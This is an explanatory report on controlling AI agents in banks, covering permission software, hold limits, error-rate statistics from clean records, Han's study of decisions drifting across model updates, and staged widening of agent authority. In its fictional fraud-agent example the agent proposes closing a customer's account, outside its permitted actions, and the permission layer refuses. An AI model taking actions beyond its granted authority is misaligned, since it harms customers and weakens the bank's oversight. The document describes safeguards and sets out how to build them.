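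A bank can introduce new rules in stages, just as it can release money in stages. *Context Is Not Authority* (2026) proposes this for agents in financial markets. A new trading rule has to pass validation and a set of test cases, then runs in "shadow mode", in which software records what the rule would have done but places no orders. The rule takes effect only after these steps, and the firm can go back to the previous version if the new one performs badly. Going back stops further bad trades but doesn't cancel the ones already made. The firm should also rehearse going back before it needs to, as Knight Capital's failed repair showed.

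Compensation is the weakest technique because it starts after the harm. It still helps if the bank pays promptly and without waiting for a complaint. For example, an agent that wrongly places a hold could trigger an automatic refund of any late fee visible in the customer's account.

### What regulation asks of the design

The US market-access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, already requires something close to separating proposal from permission. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that check each order before it reaches the market and block it if it would exceed preset credit or capital limits. The limits cover each customer's total, the broker's own total, and the price and size of individual orders. The broker must generally have direct and exclusive control of these checks.

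The rule doesn't mention AI, but it still applies when a customer's agent sends the orders. The broker must run the checks in its own systems, and a limit in the agent's instructions wouldn't satisfy the rule. The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule because its $2 million limit couldn't stop an order. The rule covers only trading, so a bank whose agent sends wires has no equally specific duty to enforce a total limit before they go out.

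Bank regulators have been less specific. SR 26-2, the April 2026 model-risk guidance, excludes generative and agentic AI, so it can apply to only part of a system. Its expectations about testing and monitoring cover the statistical model that estimates the chance of fraud, but not the agent that uses that score and the customer's history to decide what to do. A bank could therefore validate the score carefully and still have an agent that misuses it. Fixed permission rules reduce that danger, because staff can test them like any other software even if nobody has agreed on how to validate the agent.

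The US Treasury filled some of the gap in February 2026 with a voluntary risk-management framework for AI in financial services, developed with the Cyber Risk Institute, an industry body. It sets out 230 control objectives, and more of them apply as a firm relies more heavily on AI. Each objective describes a result, such as people being able to intervene in a system, and the firm chooses how to achieve it. That suits firms of different sizes, but a bank can document that a control exists without checking whether it works. Hsu and colleagues make this criticism of an older catalogue from the same institute, because it doesn't examine how running systems are set up.

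Singapore comes closer to specifying the limit. Its rules on phishing scams apply when transfers within 24 hours would take more than half the money from an account holding at least S$50,000. The bank must block or hold the transactions that would cross that threshold, and verify them with the customer or notify her, according to Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026). A programmer can turn this into a fixed rule. But a thief who knows the threshold can take 49% without triggering the rule, so a bank also needs other triggers below it.

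### A fraud agent that may hold but not close

The specification below is for a fictional US bank whose agent screens outgoing payments. It applies the earlier principle that a hold should end automatically unless a person justifies extending it.

| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Scope | Outgoing transfers from personal accounts |
| Owner | The head of fraud operations, by name |
| May do alone | Read payment history, hold a single payment, send the customer a prepared message, recommend further steps |
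| May never do | Freeze or close an account, move money, change contact details, file a report with the authorities, create other agents, change its own limits |
| When it may hold | The payment is at least $1,000 and the estimated chance of fraud is at least 5% |
| Longest hold | 24 hours, with no renewal |
| Sensitive payments | For more than half the balance, or for a house purchase: two hours, with an urgent alert to a reviewer |
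| Limit per customer | Two holds in seven days; a person decides on any others |
| Limits across the bank | 45 holds in an hour, 200 in 24 hours, 120 awaiting review |
| Early release | The customer confirms on a phone she has used for at least 30 days; above $5,000, a reviewer must also speak to her |
| If a hold expires | Software sends the payment if she has paid the recipient before; otherwise it cancels the payment and leaves the money in her account |
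| Safe state | The agent can't place holds; a fixed rule delays transfers above $10,000 to new recipients for up to four hours; the duty manager gets an alert |
| Changes | Two people must approve each one, and a higher limit takes effect after 24 hours; either person can stop the agent at once |
| Record | Every proposal, the evidence and rules used, the result and any human decision |

The $1,000 minimum comes from comparing what a hold saves with what it costs. Suppose 90% of a stolen payment is unrecoverable and reviewers stop 80% of the frauds that the agent holds. At a 5% chance of fraud, holding a $1,000 payment saves $36 on average. It also costs $34: $15 for the review and $19 for the 95% chance of causing an honest customer $20 of harm. At the same 5% chance, holding a payment below about $950 costs more than it saves.

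The bank normally expects about 100 holds a day. Five reviewers who spend 20 minutes on each can clear 120 in an eight-hour shift, so the limit on holds awaiting review is 120. If a fault made every hold wrong, the agent could place 200 in 24 hours. At an average harm of $20 each, that would total $4,000. Some customers would lose far more, and a delayed house purchase could cost thousands, so the specification treats those payments separately.

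In a normal case, a customer with $8,200 in her account sends $2,400 at 10 a.m. to someone she has never paid before. The fraud model estimates a 12% chance of fraud, and the agent proposes a hold. The permission software confirms that the payment is over $1,000 and less than half her balance, that she has had no other holds that week, and that the bank is within its hourly and daily limits. It then gives permission to hold this payment only. The payment system places the hold, and the customer gets a message. At 10:25 she confirms on her usual phone that she is paying a builder, and software releases the money.

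On Thursday another customer with $8,200 tries to send $7,000 to a new recipient. This is 85% of his balance, so the software allows only a two-hour hold and alerts a reviewer. The agent has found the same recipient in two earlier fraud cases and also proposes closing the customer's account. The software denies that request because account closure is on the prohibited list. Even if a software fault let the request through, the agent couldn't close the account, because its credential doesn't give it access to that function.

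The reviewer phones the customer after 40 minutes. The customer explains that someone claiming to be from the bank's security team told him to move his savings to a safe account. The reviewer cancels the payment but leaves the customer's account open, because he is the victim and still controls it. An agent with the power to close accounts would have cut him off from his money.

At 2:10 p.m. on Friday, the permission software stops responding. Gong and colleagues want a system to "fail closed" when it can't verify a proposal. A payment agent would then send no money, but a fraud agent would place no new holds, so fraudulent payments would go through along with legitimate ones. The bank therefore has to decide in advance how to protect customers while the agent can't act.

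After 60 seconds without a reply, the payment system switches to the safe state. It delays transfers above $10,000 to new recipients and alerts the duty manager. The 38 existing holds keep their original expiry times, because the payment system tracks them, and reviewers continue to work through them. Smaller thefts can get through. If the agent would have placed ten holds during the outage, each with a 15% chance of fraud and $2,000 at stake, reviewers would have prevented about $2,160 of permanent losses. Stopping every payment would have avoided that loss but would have delayed thousands of honest customers on a Friday afternoon.

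The permission software returns at 3:40. It discards the proposals the agent made during the outage, because the balances and payments they describe are out of date. The duty manager runs a few test cases, including a forbidden account closure, and then lets the agent place holds again.

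## When has an agent earned more authority?

When an agent becomes more reliable, its old limits can become wasteful. By the earlier formula, a bank should review any wire above about $7,400 if its agent gets one transfer in 1,000 wrong. If the agent gets only one in 10,000 wrong, the threshold rises to about $74,000, and reviews below that cost more than they save. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that teams had coped with unreliable agents by restricting them, for example by letting them read data but not change it. Firms have good reason to loosen some of those restrictions as agents make fewer mistakes.

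Accuracy is only one reason to keep a person involved, though. Even a more accurate agent can't recall a wire transfer, its losses still need a limit, and the law may still entitle the customer to a human decision. The bank also has to know that the error rate really is one in 10,000, and a clean record is weaker evidence of that than it seems.

### What 3,000 clean cases prove

Suppose an agent has paid 3,000 invoices without a serious error. An agent that makes a serious error in one payment in 1,000 would still have about a 5% chance of making none in 3,000 payments, because 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05. The bank can therefore be 95% confident that the agent's serious error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the agent would make about 100 serious errors in 100,000 payments.

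Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on an error rate is about 3/*n* after *n* independent cases without an error. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) uses it to plan tests of AI agents.

| Cases without a serious error | Highest error rate the record can't rule out | Errors in 100,000 decisions at that rate |
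|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 25,900 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

A single error increases the number of cases the bank needs. To show an error rate below 1 in 1,000, it needs about 4,700 cases if one goes wrong and 6,300 if two do. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates a similar rise for a looser standard, from 45 cases with no errors to 77 with one and 105 with two.

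The upper bound is a cautious limit, not a forecast. If the bank had considered every error rate equally likely beforehand, it would expect a rate of about 1 in 3,000 after 3,000 clean cases. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that cautious upper bounds can lead to bad decisions when people ignore what else they know. A bank with good evidence from a very similar agent should use it, but should state it openly, because an optimistic assumption about a new agent can easily outweigh a few hundred tests.

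An agent's record can also look clean because reviewers rejected its bad proposals. Taneja and Weber (2026) point out in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* that the approved actions are then evidence about the reviewers as well as the agent. If reviewers stop 60% of the mistakes and at most 1 in 1,000 approved payments is wrong, up to 1 in 400 of the agent's proposals could be wrong. The bank should therefore count the rejected proposals too. Taneja and Weber, whose company makes software for controlling agents, know of no way to work out the unsupervised error rate from approvals alone.

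Some errors, such as wrongly closed money-laundering alerts, also go unnoticed. If the bank notices only half of its agent's serious errors, 3,000 cases in which it noticed none rule out a serious error rate of 1 in 500, but not one of 1 in 1,000.

### Cases that fail together

The rule of three assumes the cases are independent. Suppose the 3,000 invoices came from 30 suppliers, each with its own template, and the agent reads a given template either always correctly or always wrongly. Then the bank has run only 30 independent tests. It can't rule out that the agent misreads almost one template in ten, and a new supplier's template could be one of them.

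A hidden common cause can also defeat several safeguards at once. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task in several steps. If the agent has an independent 1% chance of passing each of two steps, it passes both in a row once in 10,000 tries. If both steps depend on the same hidden condition, it passes both once in 100. Testing each step separately would show a 1% pass rate either way.

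The risk also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. In one of their examples, an agent had failed ten times out of ten at each of four steps. With that record, the estimated risk of it completing the task stayed below 1% over 169 attempts if every failure sent it back to the start, but over only ten attempts if it kept its progress. A bank faces a similar problem with fraudsters, who can try again using what they learned from the last attempt.

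Even a large, varied record reflects only the conditions in which the bank collected it. An agent that assessed loans well during steady growth may do badly in a recession. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent's authority can become inappropriate even if the agent hasn't changed.

### The Verifiability Gap

In August 2026 Han proposed a limit on authority that doesn't depend on accuracy. A firm should delegate a decision only if it can later explain that decision and rebuild how the agent reached it. Han calls any shortfall the Verifiability Gap:

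gap = verification required − verification available, or zero if the firm has enough

The more authority an agent has, the more evidence a firm needs to defend its work. A bank needs little evidence to defend a summary that a loan officer checked, and much more to defend a refusal that the agent issued itself. The amount needed also depends on who asks and when, since an examiner six months later may want more detail than the applicant. The amount available depends on whether the firm has a faithful explanation of the decision and can reconstruct the process behind it. Even when a decision is correct and fair, the firm can still have less evidence than it needs to defend it.

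Han tested how updates by AI providers affect financial decisions, using 32 cases, eight each on credit, trading, money-laundering alerts and portfolio rebalancing. Four versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, released over 185 days, handled each case three times. The second version chose the same action as the first in all 32 cases. Agreement then fell to 29 of 32 for both the third and fourth versions, with different cases changing each time. Every change was towards caution, such as holding a share instead of buying it. A bank using these models could have lost the ability to reproduce old decisions even if it had changed nothing itself. Anthropic had also stopped accepting the setting that reduces a model's randomness, which had helped users repeat a result.

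Han then used the same cases with a single small model, Llama 3.2, and varied how many agents shared the work. With randomness set to zero, one agent and a group of ten each repeated their own decisions perfectly, but they agreed with each other on only 16 of the 32 cases. Under ordinary settings, Han ran each case five times and measured how often the agents gave its most common answer. That share fell from 91% with one agent to 75% with five, then rose to 88% with forty. The rise came from agents treating different cases alike rather than from better reliability, and the group of forty escalated all eight money-laundering alerts.

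The credit-model study used a simple statistical formula, not a language model. Han fitted the formula to 5,808 records of applicants for home-equity credit, then refitted it on 7,745 and compared the two versions on 1,937 other applicants. They ranked risk almost equally well, scoring 0.7901 and 0.7899 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but 23 decisions changed. One applicant's risk score fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488, crossing the refusal threshold of 0.55, so the old version refused the applicant and the new one referred the case. A bank that kept only the new version couldn't reproduce the refusal, and an explanation from that version would describe a different decision. By rerunning the old version, Han reproduced the refusal and could test which facts had caused it.

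Finally, Han gave language models 32 of those real applications. The original formula had refused 12, referred 10 and approved 10. With randomness set to zero, a single Llama agent repeated every answer word for word. It would have scored perfectly on a test of repeatability, even though it approved all 32 applicants and so did not distinguish between them. With fifty agents and ordinary settings, the small model refused 30 of the 32, while a larger version of Llama referred 30.

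### What 32 cases can show

Small sets of invented cases can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. If three decisions in 32 change, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 25%. That range assumes a random sample, which Han's cases weren't. But one failure is enough to disprove a claim that a bank can always reproduce an old decision.

Whoever invents a set of cases knows that they call for different answers, so a system that treats them all alike is clearly failing. The real applications are harder to interpret because Han compared the agent's approvals with an earlier model's decisions rather than with actual repayment. The study therefore doesn't show how many of the 32 were bad loans.

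Most of the experiments with groups of agents used models far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026. A leading commercial model also gave less varied answers as the group grew, but Han tested it in only three set-ups. Larger groups also made more calls and handled longer text, so the experiments can't show which of these changes made the answers less varied. Han measured only whether the systems could repeat their decisions and left the quality of their explanations for later work.

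A bank needs better records of an agent's decisions than it kept of a loan officer's. It can question the officer, who made perhaps a few hundred decisions that year, but an agent may have made a million and can't reliably explain them afterwards. Requiring an exact replay of every decision is harder to justify. Nobody can replay a loan officer's decisions either, and it would be odd to refuse an accurate agent authority for failing a test that every person fails.

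### What a decision record should contain

Suppose the electrician challenges his loan refusal a year later. The bank needs answers to several questions.

| Question | What the bank should have kept |
|---|---|
| What did the agent see? | The tax return, the credit report and the income figure it extracted |
| What made the decision? | The scoring model itself, and the language model's version, instructions and settings |
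| Which rule applied? | The 200-point threshold in force that day |
| What happened between the steps? | Whatever each agent passed to the next |
| Who approved it? | The person's name, the time and what the screen showed |

Handovers between agents are easy to overlook. If one agent reads the tax return and passes on only "income: $84,000", no later agent can tell that the figure was actually total sales. Han argues that the firm must keep more for each step that compresses information.

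A bank can store a scoring formula and run it again in ten years, but it usually can't do the same with a language model that belongs to another company. Han suggests that the bank then either run a model on its own computers or delegate less. Running its own model may mean using a weaker one, so the bank shouldn't do this for every task. The invoice, mandate and signed permission may be enough to show whether a supplier payment was right, but a credit refusal based on a model's reading of someone's bank statements is much harder to defend without the model.

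### Evidence that expires

The reliability profiles that Hsu and colleagues propose for agents have three levels of assurance.

| Level | Who does what | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Asserted | The firm compiles its own documents and settings but runs no tests | What the firm believes it has deployed |
| 2, Validated | The firm tests the agent in its own environment | No critical control failed in the firm's tests |
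| 3, Verified | A qualified independent assessor runs the tests | The same finding, from someone outside the firm |

A firm can have different levels of evidence for an agent's autonomy, setting, permitted actions and controls. The overall level is the lowest of the four. If an assessor has verified everything except the controls, which the firm has only described, the agent is at Level 1. Tests in a shared environment with hidden scenarios have a separate label. These tests let banks compare agents but may resemble real work less closely.

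These levels grade the evidence, not how much authority the agent deserves. An assessor could verify at Level 3 that an agent drafts letters safely, but that wouldn't show whether it should send wire transfers. Hsu and colleagues also haven't settled who would qualify as an independent assessor.

Each claim expires after a set period or when something material changes, just as the financial-crime agent's approval does. A new model version can void the claim if it could alter the behaviour the firm tested. The claim can also become void if the agent gets wider access or a tool that permits more serious actions, takes on a new type of customer or work, or loses an important control, or if agents can delegate to one another in a new way. In one example, a payment agent's profile is suspended on the day its vendor releases a new model, until the bank has retested it.

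Frequent updates limit what a track record can prove. The Claude versions in Han's study came out about two months apart. An agent that makes 100 payments a day completes about 6,200 in that time, enough to rule out an error rate above roughly 1 in 2,000. Ruling out 1 in 10,000 would take 300 days. The bank can stay on an older version for a while, or rerun 3,000 stored invoices on the new one overnight, but those invoices won't include future frauds. The bank has to guard against errors too rare for the record to rule out with spending caps and other limits that hold even if the agent is less reliable than its record suggests.

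### From shadow running to wider limits

A firm can extend an agent's authority in stages. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) recommends that IT teams let an agent investigate real problems without changing anything, then act under supervision, and only then act alone within limits. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a similar path for work that includes credit requests. It tracks how often staff accept the agent's suggestions, though staff who approve suggestions without checking them would inflate that rate.

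Here is how a bank might apply the stages to an agent that handles 100 invoices a day from the bank's own suppliers. The thresholds are invented.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What it needs to move up |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Record what it would pay, while staff pay as before | 3,000 proposals with no wrong payee or amount, from at least 300 suppliers |
| Approval | Propose payments for a person to approve | Another 3,000 without a serious error, counting rejected proposals, and reviewers who catch at least 60% of planted errors |
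| Limited action | Pay known suppliers up to $1,000 each and $20,000 a day in total | 6,000 payments without a serious error, and records from which staff can rebuild 50 out of 50 sampled payments |
| Wider limits | Pay known suppliers up to $5,000 each and $60,000 a day in total | New evidence for any further increase |

The cap on each payment depends on the highest error rate the bank can't rule out. When the agent starts to act alone, that rate is one in 1,000 payments, or one error every ten days. With a $1,000 cap, errors at that rate would cost at most $100 a day on average. After 6,000 more payments without an error, the rate falls to about one in 2,000, and a $5,000 cap allows an average loss of up to $250 a day. The daily totals limit the loss if every payment on one day goes wrong for the same reason.

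The bank should set these criteria before it sees the results. Otherwise it may keep adjusting the agent's confidence threshold until the agent passes. *READY or Not* (2026) describes a test that sets this threshold using one set of cases, freezes it, and measures success on 375 others. When a bank tests many agents, some may also pass by luck. If 100 agents all had error rates exactly at the limit, about five would pass a test at 95% confidence.

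Before each promotion, the bank can run every test case several times and count it as a pass only if all the runs succeed. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) uses this measure. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting a case right on each run, and the runs are independent, it has only a 77% chance of passing five in a row. When the agent fails in real use, staff should add that case to the tests permanently, so that they catch the fault if it returns in a later version.

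Reducing an agent's authority should take much less evidence than increasing it. One payment to the wrong account is a good reason to stop the agent from acting alone while staff investigate, even though one error in 6,000 is compatible with a very low error rate. A new model or a new source of invoices should send the agent back to shadow running. A rise in rejected proposals, or in planted errors that reviewers miss, should at least prevent a promotion. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends deciding in advance what will stop a limited rollout. The bank also needs someone to trace payments already sent. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) warns that restoring old settings doesn't undo effects outside the system.

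This path works well for invoices because staff can establish the right answer within days. It works less well for credit refusals because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. In shadow running, the bank finds out only whether the agent agrees with its loan officers, who may be wrong. The bank could learn more by approving small loans to a random sample of the borderline applicants the agent would refuse, and accepting some losses.

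### Can people take the decision back?

All of these plans assume that people can resume the work, despite the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. Han adds that this loss widens the Verifiability Gap. Sisodia describes a related problem: the junior employees whom AI helps most are often those who used to learn by doing the tasks it now does. A bank that stops training junior underwriters will eventually run out of senior underwriters.

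The direct evidence comes from outside finance. Sisodia cites an experiment in high-school mathematics in which unrestricted access to GPT improved students' practice work but could make the students perform worse when they later worked without it. A version designed as a tutor avoided much of the harm. Experienced underwriters may keep their skills longer than students still learning theirs, so the size of the effect in a bank is unknown.

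Some lost skills don't matter. Few banks need staff who can add long columns of figures by hand, because calculators rarely fail and are easy to replace. The objection about lost skills is stronger for credit or fraud decisions, because a bank may have to withdraw an agent after a model update and have people judge cases the next morning.

The number of staff matters as much as their skill. Suppose an agent decides 2,000 loan applications a month, and a person would need 40 minutes for each. Doing that work by hand would take about nine people. If the bank switches the agent off and has kept only two, they can decide 450 a month, and the other 1,550 applicants have to wait. Under that pressure, managers will be tempted to switch the agent back on before anyone has found the fault.

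A bank could have people decide 5% of applications without seeing the agent's answer. In this example, that is 100 cases a month, or 50 for each of the two underwriters. These cases would take about 67 hours of work and would also let the bank keep comparing the agent with its staff. For training, Sisodia proposes that people first do a task unaided, then look for planted errors in an AI's work, and later apply the skill to a new case. Nobody has yet tested whether this sequence preserves the judgement of bank staff.

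The bank should also rehearse the withdrawal by switching the agent off for a day each quarter. Staff would work from the original documents and the fallback rules, and managers would count the delays and mistakes. If the staff can't keep up, the bank should hire more people or give the agent fewer cases before it raises any limit.
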